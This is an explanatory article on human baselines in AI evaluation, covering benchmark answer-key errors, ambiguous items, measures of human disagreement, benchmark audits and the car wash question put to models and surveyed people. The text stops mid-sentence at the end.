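# Human baselines in AI evaluation: how to tell whether a model's errors are non-human

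## What a human baseline is, and what the claim of a non-human error assumes

A user of the social network Mastodon asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four told him to walk, which would leave the car at home.

The post drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that one theme of the discussion was that such systems cannot infer prerequisites that people take for granted. This complaint compares machines with people, but it relies on a guess about how people would perform. A human baseline replaces that guess with the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same questions that a model receives. Researchers mostly use human baselines to judge how well a system scores. Judging whether it makes the same kinds of errors as people is harder, because that requires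 knowing which wrong answers people give and how often.

### Models, benchmarks and baselines

Chatbots run on language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word in a sequence (Millière 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). The model continues the user's text, called the prompt, word by word. The software usually picks each word by a weighted random draw, so the same prompt can yield different answers. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) warn that results can vary wildly between attempts, particularly on complex tasks with several steps. Researchers therefore use repeated runs, in which they give the model the same prompt many times and count how often each answer appears, whereas a screenshot of a chatbot's blunder records only one run.

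A benchmark is a standard test for models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a task plus a metric, which together represent some ability of interest. In GSM8K, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning and the task is a set of grade-school word problems. Each problem is an item. The answer key lists the accepted answers, and the metric is exact match, which counts a response as correct only if it agrees with the key. Accuracy is the share of items answered correctly by this measure. Of the benchmarks reviewed in the paper, 81.3% use exact match in their scoring, so scores on most of them depend heavily on the key being right.

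Accuracy looks like a direct measurement of ability. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that it is an inference, and that averaging over items tacitly adopts a model from the testing of people:

*observed score = true score + random error*

The model assumes that the errors average out to zero and do not depend on ability. Jo and Wilson argue that language models violate this. Rewording an item, changing a setting or altering the surrounding conversation can shift the score systematically, so they would write:

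*observed score = true score + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error*

Two evaluators who differ in any of the middle terms can report different accuracies for the same model and both be counting correctly.

Burnell and colleagues recommend a large sample of people who do the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. They propose a demographically representative group of adults with at least an upper secondary education. In practice, baselines can be quite different. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build AI agents, uses two people per task, with a soft limit of four hours and permission to use an AI coding assistant. Its human baseline therefore measures people with AI help. A baseline figure is hard to interpret without knowing who the people were and what resources they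 had.

### Human-level and human-like

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes human-level systems from human-like ones. A system is human-level on a test if it is as accurate as a stated group of people, whatever method it uses. It is human-like if its pattern of answers, errors and uncertainty resembles theirs, regardless of its accuracy. If people split 70 to 30 between two answers, a human-like system should reflect that split rather than always give the majority answer.

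Measured against chess masters, the chess engine Stockfish is at least human-level, but it is not human-like. It is the strongest engine, according to *Maia-2* (2024), and beats any human player, but it predicts human moves poorly. Maia, the subject of *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), is human-like but plays below master level. It is a set of neural networks trained to predict the moves of players rated between 1100 and 1900, including their weak moves. Maia's lowest accuracy was 46%, when a version trained on 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. That matched the highest accuracy that any tested version of Stockfish, or of the engine Leela, reached for players of any strength.

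A model's accuracy and its agreement with humans can differ within a single test. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) scores vision models on silhouettes against both the object's true class and the most common answer among ten human observers. The two scores diverge where the observers tend to be wrong, because a model that repeats their mistake gains agreement and loses accuracy.

Claims of "human-level" performance also depend on the benchmark and on the sample of people, as *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out. Even a well-measured accuracy gap doesn't show what kind of errors the model makes. A model that scores 95% where people score 90% may make a few mistakes that no person would make, and one that scores 60% may make only mistakes that people also make.

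### The argument in four premises

People who call a model's mistake non-human are relying, usually without spelling it out, on an argument like this:

1. The answer that the key counts as wrong is wrong.
2. Comparable people seldom give that answer.
3. The people and the model took the same test.
4. Their errors differ in pattern, and not only in number.

Therefore the error is non-human: a wrong answer that attentive people, under comparable conditions, rarely or never give.

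The answer key can be wrong, or it can list one answer to a question that competent readers interpret in two ways. In the second case, an answer that differs from the key may reflect a different reading, not an error. Ying and colleagues gave human participants items from nine benchmarks and found that the participants often disagreed with the key.

Calling a model's error non-human assumes that people seldom give the same answer, which is a factual claim about people. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* tells readers that if they are human they most likely said "drive". That is a sensible guess, and a survey of ordinary people exists to check it, but nobody has run one for most viral questions. The relevant figure is the share of people who gave the model's wrong answer, which can't be worked out from their overall accuracy. If 15 people in 100 miss an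 item, all 15 may have given the model's answer, or none of them.

Unequal test conditions can by themselves produce a gap between human and model scores. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of experiments that give human participants instructions, practice trials and attention checks but give the model only the question. The difference in scores then reflects a mix of ability and preparation, which is one reason psychologists separate competence (what a system can do under ideal conditions) from performance (what it does on a given test).

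The premise about pattern is needed even when people rarely give the model's answer, because an answer can be rare simply because people make few errors on that test. Suppose that people get 90 items right out of 100 on average and a model gets 70. The model resembles a weaker person if it misses the 30 items that people find hardest, but not if it solves those and misses 30 that nearly everyone gets right. Its accuracy is the same in both cases, and one striking mistake is not enough to tell them apart.

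Jo and Wilson argue that the evidence already favours a difference in pattern between models and people, citing work on models' sensitivity to rephrasing, distractors and formatting. But Burnell and colleagues note that quirks in a task's structure can raise or lower people's scores as well as those of AI systems. A model's sensitivity to wording is non-human only to the extent that people's performance stays stable when they see the same rewordings.

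Even if all four premises are true, they do not establish that the model was not reasoning. That conclusion also requires, roughly, the premise that anything able to reason would make only the mistakes people make. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give grounds for doubting this premise. They imagine a model that has learned a general procedure for addition which differs from the one people use. It would work on sums it had never seen, and they see no reason to deny that it can add. A model that looked up memorised sums in a giant table would differ because its method would not generalise to new sums. By that standard, an odd mistake counts against a model if the model also fails on other items that call for the same ability, but not merely because the mistake is odd.

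Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that human thought is the only proper standard because it is the only undisputed case of thinking in language. They agree that human thought is the place to start looking, but not that resembling it is a necessary condition.

Making exactly the same mistakes as people does not show that a model reasons as they do, either. Ying and colleagues define human-likeness by behaviour alone and allow that a system could reach human-like judgements through entirely non-human internal representations. They also cite the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 argument that a machine could produce human-like outputs without any genuine thought.

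### How often researchers measure the people

Most benchmark papers have no data on people at all. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers, each of which introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models, and asked of each whether it presented a human baseline on the task. The answer was yes for 146 and no for 305. (The two counts add up to 451, slightly more than the number of papers, as do several other tallies in the review. The published share of 32.4% matches the larger total.)

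The papers came from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, none later than 2024, so the review misses tests that companies publish without peer review and everything from the past two years. A keyword search cut 46,114 papers to 2,189, a small OpenAI model narrowed those to 522, and 29 experts made the final selection and coded the papers. More recent work does not suggest an improvement. *AppSci-Bench*, from November 2026, still describes baselines without AI as rare among benchmarks for AI agents.

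Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers and agreed 80.5% of the time on the question about human baselines, compared with an average of 68.1% across all the questions. They still disagreed on about one paper in five, but errors on this scale probably do not change the overall finding. Even if every disagreement arose because one reviewer overlooked a baseline, the true share of papers with a baseline would be roughly 46%, still a minority. That estimate is loose because the sample is small.

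The criteria for a "yes" are also loose. The coding question sets no minimum number of participants and no requirements for who they were or what conditions they worked under. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* cites reviews of existing baselines that found small or convenience samples, people and models tested on different sets of items, and no estimates of uncertainty. A paper can get a "yes" by reporting a single average for people, which doesn't show which wrong answers they gave. So at most 146 of these papers could support a claim about what people seldom say, and the real number is probably much lower.

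Ying and colleagues argue that some benchmarks don't need human data. They exempt areas such as theorem proving and protein structure prediction, where the aim is to surpass human performance and copying human errors might do harm. They criticize tests that draw on psychology and claim to measure human-like performance. A surprising number of these, they write, use no human data.

### Two opposite mistakes

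Without data on how people perform, those arguing about a model's blunder tend to interpret it according to what they already believed. In the car wash case, IBM describes sceptics who took the model's answer as proof that AI is not so intelligent, and defenders who blamed the question for leaving out information.

Defenders of a model can excuse any failure by saying that the question was ambiguous, that people would have made mistakes too, or that the prompt was unfair. Any of these may be true in a given case, but each is a claim about an item or about people that data could refute. A defender who makes such a claim without data is guessing, just as the sceptic was.

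The sceptics risk holding models to a standard that people do not meet. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this anthropofabulation in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021). It combines a human-centred definition of a mental capacity with an exaggerated view of how well people perform. The exaggeration comes from introspection and cultural tradition, in which human thought appears rational, transparent to itself and independent of its surroundings. Anthropofabulation has already distorted research on animals. Experimenters have compared humans tested on the lap of a familiar caregiver with chimpanzees tested by strangers behind Plexiglas, and overlooked the difference in conditions because they assumed that human performance could not depend on such support.

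Buckner finds the same bias in the common criticism that programs that learn from rewards exploit loopholes in the scoring and never learn the real task. People also exploit such loopholes. Players of the video game *Fallout 4* discovered that building and dismantling copper statues earned a few experience points each time, and some did it for twelve hours straight. People usually blame the game's badly designed reward and don't conclude that the players lack genuine rationality.

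Buckner grants that there may be good reasons to demand more of deep learning systems than of people. A hospital could sensibly refuse a model that makes as many mistakes as its staff, and of the same kinds, because of the harm those mistakes could do. That reason would hold even if every mistake were human-like.

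## Questions with more than one defensible answer

SVAMP, a benchmark of elementary arithmetic problems, has an item about 14 bags that each hold the same number of cookies. There are 28 cookies and 86 candies in total, and the question is how many bags of cookies there are. The answer key lists 2, the number of cookies in each bag, so a model that correctly answers 14 is marked wrong.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) lists this item among the faults found in fifteen popular benchmarks. The kind of fault in an item determines what we can infer from a model's answer to it.

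### Five kinds of problem item

The cookie item has one correct answer, but the answer key lists a different one. Correcting the key fixes the item, and the model's answer no longer counts as an error.

Competent readers can reasonably interpret an ambiguous item in two or more ways that lead to different answers, so correcting the key does not help. Social IQA, a set of questions about everyday situations, has an item about Jan, who searched the house one night because she was scared that a robber could be there. The question is why she did this, and the options are "be safe", "was afraid of criminals" and "secure". Only the fear of criminals is correct according to the key. But "why" can refer to the cause of an action or to its purpose, and a reader who takes it to mean purpose has good reason to choose "be safe". When Ying and colleagues showed the item to people, most of them rated all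 three options as highly likely. Puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples, such as those in the ARC tests, are ambiguous in the same way if a second rule fits the examples.

An underspecified item has a clear meaning but leaves out a fact that the answer depends on. One mathematics question in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, refers to the equations of a curve but omits them, so anyone answering can only guess. Such gaps are harder to notice in longer tasks. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, a model must fix a problem in real software, and hidden automatic tests check the result. One task asks for a diagram tool to display Python type hints. Its tests import a function called "get_annotation", which is not in the task description, so an engineer who solved the problem under any other name would fail. The people who defended the chatbots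 over the car wash question were in effect claiming that it was underspecified.

Some questions are clear and complete but have no single correct answer, because they call for a judgement. One moral question in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, is whether a self-driving car whose brakes have suddenly failed should continue or swerve. The answer key lists not continuing as correct. A model that gives the other answer may be in a minority, or its answer may be one that its developers would not want, but neither makes the answer wrong in the way that an arithmetic mistake is wrong.

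Trick questions rely on the reader's usual charity towards the speaker. When asked how many months have 28 days, many people say one, because they assume the speaker means exactly 28. The riddle's answer is twelve, which is correct if the words are taken literally. The answer "one" is therefore wrong, but it is poor evidence of non-human thinking because a cooperative listener would give it too.

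Benchmarks can contain such tricks even when nobody intended a riddle. SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, includes questions that the accompanying passage does not answer, to see whether models abstain. Vendrow and colleagues quote one: "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" They traced it to a worker who had replaced "is" with "isn't" in an answerable question. A helpful reader would probably take "isn't" for a typo, give the figure, and be marked wrong.

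### What people answered on nine benchmarks

Ying and colleagues measured how often people agree with benchmark answer keys. They drew 30 items at random from each of nine benchmarks, and every item had a single accepted answer. Seven of the benchmarks came from BIG-Bench. The other two, BigToM and an ambiguous-story task from ToMBench, test reasoning about what other people believe and intend. They collected 2,685 responses from 117 paid participants recruited through the online platform Prolific.

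Participants used one slider, from 0 to 100, to show how far they agreed and a second to show how confident they were, whereas a model would pick an option. The researchers then converted the ratings into answers. On a yes-or-no item, a rating above 50 counted as yes. Where each option had its own slider, the highest-rated option counted as the participant's choice. On the social support task, which asks whether a remark is unsupportive, neutral or supportive, the researchers divided the scale into thirds.

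| Task | Options | Published chance level | Agreement with key | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple ethical questions | 2 or 3 | 50% | 88% | 300 |
| BigToM | 2 | 50% | 82% | 285 |
| Irony identification | 2 | 50% | 73% | 270 |
| Fantasy reasoning | 2 | 50% | 73% | 210 |
| Dark humour detection | 2 | 50% | 73% | 660 |
| Moral permissibility | 2 | 50% | 72% | 330 |
| Social IQA | 3 | 33% | 68% | 180 |
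| Ambiguous stories | 4 | 25% | 53% | 120 |
| Social support | 3 | 50% | 45% | 330 |

People's agreement with the answer key averaged 69.7% across the nine tasks. On social support it was 45%, which the paper describes as below chance. This seems to be a mistake, because the paper defines chance as one divided by the number of options, which is 33% for this task's three options. People did better than chance, but they still disagreed with the key more often than they agreed with it.

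One social support item is the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The correct answer in the key is "unsupportive." Participants gave the remark an average of 69.4 out of 100, just inside the supportive third of the scale, with a standard deviation of 21.6. A model that labeled it supportive would be marked wrong, even though its answer would match that of most participants.

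Ying and colleagues acknowledge that these tasks are subjective and chose them partly for that reason. The 69.7% figure therefore does not show how often people would dispute the answer key of an arithmetic or chemistry test. But the tasks' subjectivity does little to justify their answer keys, because a benchmark should not score a question with no single right answer as though it had one.

The sliders are a more serious problem. Someone who rates a joke at 49 counts as rejecting it and someone who rates it at 51 counts as accepting it, though their ratings hardly differ. A forced choice between two options might have produced more agreement with the key, or less. Some of the disagreement may also come from careless responding. The separate confidence ratings partly address this worry, because participants often reported high confidence in ratings near the middle of the scale. On some irony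 and fantasy items, such as the remark "Life is good. Maybe you should try getting one", which is ironic according to the key, participants clustered at both ends and were confident there too. Another response format could well change the exact percentages in the table, but hedging cannot produce a split between confident people at opposite ends of the scale, and it is hard to see how the format alone could.

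The averages also combine items where the answer key went against most people's intuition, items where people split into groups that gave different answers, and items where people were unsure. Separating these cases requires the distribution of answers to each item. Ying and colleagues add that a spread of answers can come from the evidence, as when an object in a picture is blurred, or from confusion about what the question is asking. Only the first kind belongs in a test of how people reason under uncertainty.

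### Measuring disagreement

Much of the work on such distributions uses natural language inference, a task in which people read two sentences and say how the second relates to the first. The best-known dataset is SNLI. According to *SHALA-LLM* (2026), its builders showed annotators the caption of a photograph and asked them to write three new sentences: one definitely true given the caption (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction).

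Take an invented item. The first sentence is "A woman is carrying a suitcase through a station" and the second is "She is leaving town." Suppose that 60 people out of 100 choose neutral, 30 choose entailment and 10, who perhaps picture her arriving, choose contradiction. The simplest measure of agreement is the majority share, here 60%. It ignores how the other 40 people answered. Entropy takes them into account:

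*H = −Σ p log₂ p*

where *p* is the share of people who chose each answer. Entropy is 0 bits if everyone agrees and 1.58 bits if three answers are equally common. For this item it is 1.30 bits. If all 40 dissenters had chosen entailment, the majority share would still be 60% but the entropy would fall to 0.97.

Neither number compares people with a model. For that one needs a distance between two distributions. A simple one adds up the differences between the shares and halves the total:

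*D = ½ Σ |p − q|*

where *q* is the share of a model's repeated runs that gave each answer. *D* is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Here are three imaginary models, each run 100 times on the item:

| | Neutral | Entailment | Contradiction | Entropy (bits) | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 30 | 10 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Model A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
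| Model B | 50 | 30 | 20 | 1.49 | 0.10 |
| Model C | 10 | 30 | 60 | 1.30 | 0.50 |

If the answer key is neutral, Model A scores 100%, Model B 50% and Model C 10%, even though Model B's answers are the most like people's. Model C's answers have the same entropy as people's but are the least like them, because it mostly gives the answer that people give least often. People score 60%, and two of them picked at random would agree only 46% of the time. A single answer of "entailment" from a model on this item would match the answer of three people in ten.

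Ying and colleagues recommend two other distances. Kullback–Leibler divergence is common in machine learning, but it becomes infinite if the model never gives an answer that some people gave, as with Model A. Wasserstein distance suits slider ratings, because it treats a rating of 60 as closer to 70 than to 0.

All these measures describe a group, and a group can be divided even when each person in it is certain. Ying and colleagues give the example of The Dress, a photograph of a dress whose colours people see in two different ways. The pooled answers look like uncertainty, although each viewer is quite sure. The dress also has a real colour that anyone could check, so disagreement among people does not by itself prove that a question lacks a right answer.

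Small samples make the measured distribution of human answers unreliable. With 100 respondents, a majority share of 60% has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points either way. With ten respondents, the margin is about 30 points. Ying and colleagues had ten responses per item on average, and only four per item on the ambiguous stories, so their averages for whole tasks are more reliable than the distribution for any single item.

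For a long time, dataset builders treated disagreement as noise and chose the label by majority vote. SNLI and a similar dataset, MNLI, had five labels on each item their builders checked. If three annotators chose one label and two did not, the two might have been careless. Even if 90% of people agree on an item, exactly three of five annotators would choose the majority answer about 7% of the time.

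Collecting more labels can help show whether a split vote reflects chance or real disagreement. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) presents ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels for each of its SNLI and MNLI items, all of which had previously split three to two. If a few careless annotators had caused the splits, most of the new labels should have agreed. Researchers still use the dataset as a record of human disagreement, as *SHALA-LLM* does in a study of training on ambiguous labels, which suggests that the labels did not converge. Because the SNLI and MNLI items were selected for their close votes, they cannot show how common such disagreement is in language inference generally. ChaosNLI's third part does not have this limitation, since it covers the whole development set of another dataset, αNLI.

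### Audits of answer keys

In arithmetic or virology, a wrong answer key is a more likely problem than a question with several defensible answers, and experts can check for it directly. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), 14 experts rechecked a sample of MMLU, from which the paper estimates that 6.49% of the questions in the full test contain errors. Error rates vary widely by subject. In virology, 57% of the questions they examined had errors, including 33% with a wrong key, 14% that were unclear and 4% with more than one correct answer. A virologist who answered all of these questions correctly would have been marked wrong on about a third of them.

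To find suspect questions, Vendrow and colleagues gave their sampled questions to several leading models and inspected by hand every one that at least one model missed. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, such as a GSM8K problem that gives the number of cow stalls as ten and later as twenty. They call the cleaned sets "platinum" benchmarks, meaning that a perfect score is attainable.

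Cleaning the benchmarks removed a large share of the models' errors. On SVAMP, the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3, so about three quarters of the apparent mistakes came from flaws in the benchmark. On the Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to, the average fell only from 16.6 to 15.0. One item there says that stirring coffee with a pen was a bad idea because "it got full of ink", and asks what "it" was. Most of the models, which date from January 2025 or earlier, chose the pen instead of the coffee. One model correctly divided 4,422 students by 6 seats to get 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. These are still errors after the answer key has been checked, but Vendrow and colleagues did not test whether people make them too.

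Auditors also make mistakes. Vendrow and colleagues' audit and the 2024 recheck of MMLU had 100 high-school mathematics questions in common, and the two teams agreed on 99. On the other question, an expert in the 2024 recheck had replaced a correct answer in the key with a wrong one.

The hardest tests are the most difficult to audit because few people know the right answers. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions at the limits of academic knowledge. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it with nearly 1,000 contributors. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse checked its biology and chemistry questions against published literature, using human reviewers and AI tools. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, about 29% of these questions had incorrect or misleading answers.

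The organisers give lower figures in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). They estimate that experts dispute 15.4% of the whole public set and about 18% of a subset in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed. The organisers argue that this standard is too strict. In several cases one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer others had doubted, and some questions draw on laboratory experience that can't be found in the literature. These are fair points about single reviewers, but they also mean that qualified people who consult the literature will disagree with the key on a fair number of the exam's questions.

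In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions, passing 668 unchanged, repairing and certifying 1,143, and leaving 689 as uncertain. Fewer than 1,143 questions had wrong answer keys, because some repairs were only to the accompanying worked solutions, which do not affect a model's score. Among the questions that did not pass at once, the problems varied by field. In mathematics and in biology and medicine, more than a third of these answers were plainly wrong. In engineering and the humanities, reviewers mostly could not establish whether the answer was right.

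The repairs raised the scores of leading models by 7 to 10 percentage points on the full test, and by 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. Some of that gain may come from the method, since the researchers used models' answers to help find suspect questions, and corrections found that way tend to favour models. But experts made the final decisions, and some corrections are easy to follow. One question was about a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger model accepts or rejects it. Test-takers had to say how often the draft would be accepted if the two models were identical. In theory the answer is "always", but the answer key gave "less than always" because a graphics chip can use different computing routines for the two models and get slightly different numbers.

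The repairs also reduced the models' measured overconfidence. Calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the repaired questions. Part of the apparent overconfidence had come from errors in the answer key.

More recent audits cover far more material, mostly by using AI systems to inspect it. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) ran an automated auditor on 168 benchmarks and found critical issues in over 25.7% of the tasks. These issues include software conflicts as well as ambiguous wording and wrong answers. For *Jais 3* (2026), three leading models reviewed suspect items from 15 sets of Arabic test questions. The audit removed 5.3% of 69,168 items, with about half of the removals due to a wrong answer key. The removal rate ranged from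 0.6% to 18.2% across the sets.

These percentages can't be read as a ranking, because some auditors count only wrong keys and others count any serious defect. They do show that a well-known benchmark normally has a few per cent of bad items and can have a quarter or more. Faults also spread from one dataset to another. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced some wrong labels to older datasets whose errors later benchmarks had copied unchanged.

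### Why failed items are the most suspect

Suppose a test has 1,000 items, 50 of which have wrong answer keys, and a model answers 90% of the other 950 correctly. It fails 95 of those. If its answers never match the wrong keys, it is also marked wrong on all 50 bad items, for a total of 145 failures. The bad items make up 5% of the test but 34% of the failures, which are the items anyone would cite as evidence against the model.

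In general, if *e* is the share of wrong keys and *a* is the model's accuracy on sound items, then

*share of failures due to wrong keys = e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))*

As models improve, errors in the answer key account for a larger share of their recorded failures. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, they account for about 10% of the failures of a model that solves half of the correctly keyed questions, and 84% for a model that solves 99% of them. Most of a very strong model's recorded failures may therefore reflect bad questions rather than mistakes by the model.

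A test built from questions that models fail is prone to collecting questions with wrong answer keys. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam could submit a short-answer question only if every model they tried got it wrong, and the best questions shared a prize pool of $500,000. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 defeated the models and went on to human review. If, for illustration, 5% of the attempts had wrong keys and the models failed all of them, then 3,500 of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers, or 27%, would have had wrong keys. Reviewers later cut the set to 2,500, but the organisers did not expect them to verify every solution in full, so a question with a wrong key had a good chance of getting through.

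Careful screening does not remove the effect. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500. It later audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 59.4% of these had serious flaws, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark even if every unaudited task is sound.

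OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken, and it has withdrawn the recommendation.

A model's success on a broken item can be more revealing than its failure. GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI's reviewers had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not specify, and the model recalled in its written reasoning the release notes of the software version that had introduced it. The model had apparently seen the solution in its training data. A person working only from the task description would probably have failed.

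When models agree on an answer that differs from the key, they have usually made the same mistake, at least in cybersecurity. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) looked at cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models chose the same answer and the key listed another. An AI system that consulted authoritative sources checked 998 of them and found the key wrong in 23.8% of cases and right in 65.4%. Most of the rest were uncertain.

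Auditors who inspect only the items that models fail will also miss bad items that models pass. If every model reads an ambiguous question as its author did, or repeats the author's error, auditors won't inspect that question. Vendrow and colleagues therefore call their counts a lower bound, and *Jais 3* notes the same limitation. Land and Bikel flagged suspect items with a statistical indicator based on item response theory, which models how answers depend on a test-taker's ability and an item's properties. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. To estimate how many items in a test are bad, auditors need a random sample that includes items the models got right.

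Viral chatbot mistakes are selected in a similar way, but less carefully. Users post answers that look absurd and ignore those that look fine, and nobody reviews the question before it spreads. A question that becomes famous because chatbots fail it is therefore more likely than an ordinary question to be ambiguous, underspecified or a trick.

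## What a survey of ordinary people can show: the car wash question

Unlike most viral questions, the car wash question has been used in a survey of people. In February 2026 Opper, which sells developers access to many language models through one service, put the question to 53 models. Rapidata, which sells human feedback, put it to 10,000 people. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 71.5% of the people chose "drive".

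Both companies stood to gain from the attention. Wunderlich's article appeared on Opper's site and recommends Opper's tools for making models more reliable. This is no reason to think the figures are false, and Opper offers its full data for download. But the article describes the survey in only a few sentences, so much is unclear about who the 10,000 people were and how they answered.

### One run and ten runs

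Opper gave the models only the question and used their default settings. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and fill in a field for its reasons. On a single run, 11 models chose "drive" and 42 chose "walk". Opper then ran every model ten more times. Five models chose "drive" every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4.

| Runs that ended in "drive" | Number of models |
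|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 5 |
| 8 of 10 | 2 |
| 7 of 10 | 1 (GPT-5) |
| 4 to 6 of 10 | 5 |
| 1 or 2 of 10 | 7 |
| 0 of 10 | 33 |

The models chose "drive" about as often when the question was repeated, in 21% of the single runs and 20% of the 530 later ones. Wunderlich writes that the results got worse over ten runs, but the standard had risen from one correct answer to ten out of ten. Repetition mostly showed which of the single results were luck. Sonar, from the search company Perplexity, chose "drive" the first time and then "walk" ten times in a row. GLM-4.7 failed the first time and then got six out of ten.

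Sonar's one correct answer was based on the argument that walking burns calories, producing food takes energy, and driving 50 metres therefore pollutes less. This argument had nothing to do with where the car was. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why "drive" on its own is weak evidence that a model has taken into account that the car must come along: the model may just tend to favour driving in questions of this type.

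To tell these apart, Li and colleagues took seven models that anyone can download and compared the probabilities each assigned to "walk" and "drive". They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and asked about two errands, washing the car and getting a coffee. If a model takes into account that the car has to be at the car wash, distance should not affect its answer to that question, but it had a large effect in all seven. The preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way for both errands, and asking about the car wash only shifted the answers somewhat towards driving across all distances.

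Six of the seven models preferred walking at 100 metres and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving at every distance, but it also showed little preference for walking to get a coffee 10 metres away. In Opper's test, where it also had to give reasons, it chose "drive" in one of ten runs.

### Later models, and no second survey

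Newer models did better, though unevenly. Horrocks (2026), in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, collected 89 answers, most of them from consumer chat apps, between March and May 2026 and counted 34 as failures. In this slightly different wording, the car was dirty and the car wash was 100 feet away, but the speaker never mentioned wanting to wash the car. In OpenAI's app, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all failed when the mode that lets them reason before answering was off. With it on, all but GPT-5.4 passed. Claude Opus 4.7 passed in a mode where the model decides how much to reason. Grok 4.3 failed in its version of that mode but passed in two others.

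Each of these results comes from a single run, so some may be luck, as Sonar's was. The failures are also not independent. With reasoning off, the four GPT models gave the same wrong answer word for word, so their failures are closer to one observation than to four.

Opper has continued to poll models on the question. In one undated *AI Roundtable Poll* of 50 models, 36 of the 49 votes went to walking. Claude Opus 4.8, polled alone in another *AI Roundtable Poll*, chose "drive". When Opper changed the options to walking or taking "my car", all six models chose the car. One, Sonar Pro, supported its answer by describing the published car wash test and how models fail it, so a model can now answer correctly because it has read about the question.

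Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, said the question no longer works because models have learned it from Reddit. If they have, that learning doesn't seem to carry over reliably to similar questions. In July 2026 Li and colleagues asked ten models whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, and on average the models said "drive" 46% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 16 questions of this type correctly in every run, while GPT-5.4 was right in 47% of its runs.

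A model's score also depends on the text around the question. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* began when an interview-coaching system correctly answered "drive", although every standalone chatbot the author tried said "walk". A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a short reasoning framework before the question, and the model answered "drive" in all 100 runs. When the same framework was put inside two longer prompts like those in commercial products, the model answered "drive" in 6 of 20 runs with one and 0 of 20 with the other.

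No paper seems to have repeated the survey of people. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built 1,145 related traps, such as a plan to carry water with a slotted spoon. The best of the 12 models they tested, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided 54.8% of the traps. The researchers kept only traps that a strong model had failed during construction. They collected no human data, so nobody knows how many of the traps would catch people.

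*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) includes a question about whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. Tang writes that "every human immediately recognizes" the answer. The paper also cites Opper's article, in which 28.5% of people got almost the same question wrong, and lists the lack of a formal human baseline as a limitation.

### Whether GPT-5 matched the average person

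Wunderlich concludes that GPT-5, at 7 out of 10, "answered about as reliably as the average human". The two percentages are close, but ten runs are too few to estimate a model's underlying rate precisely. The 95% interval for 7 out of 10, the range of rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 40% to 89%. A model with a 50% chance of being right on each run would score 7 or more about 17% of the time, and one with a 90% chance would score 7 or less about 7% of the time.

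For the survey, the same calculation gives a much narrower range:

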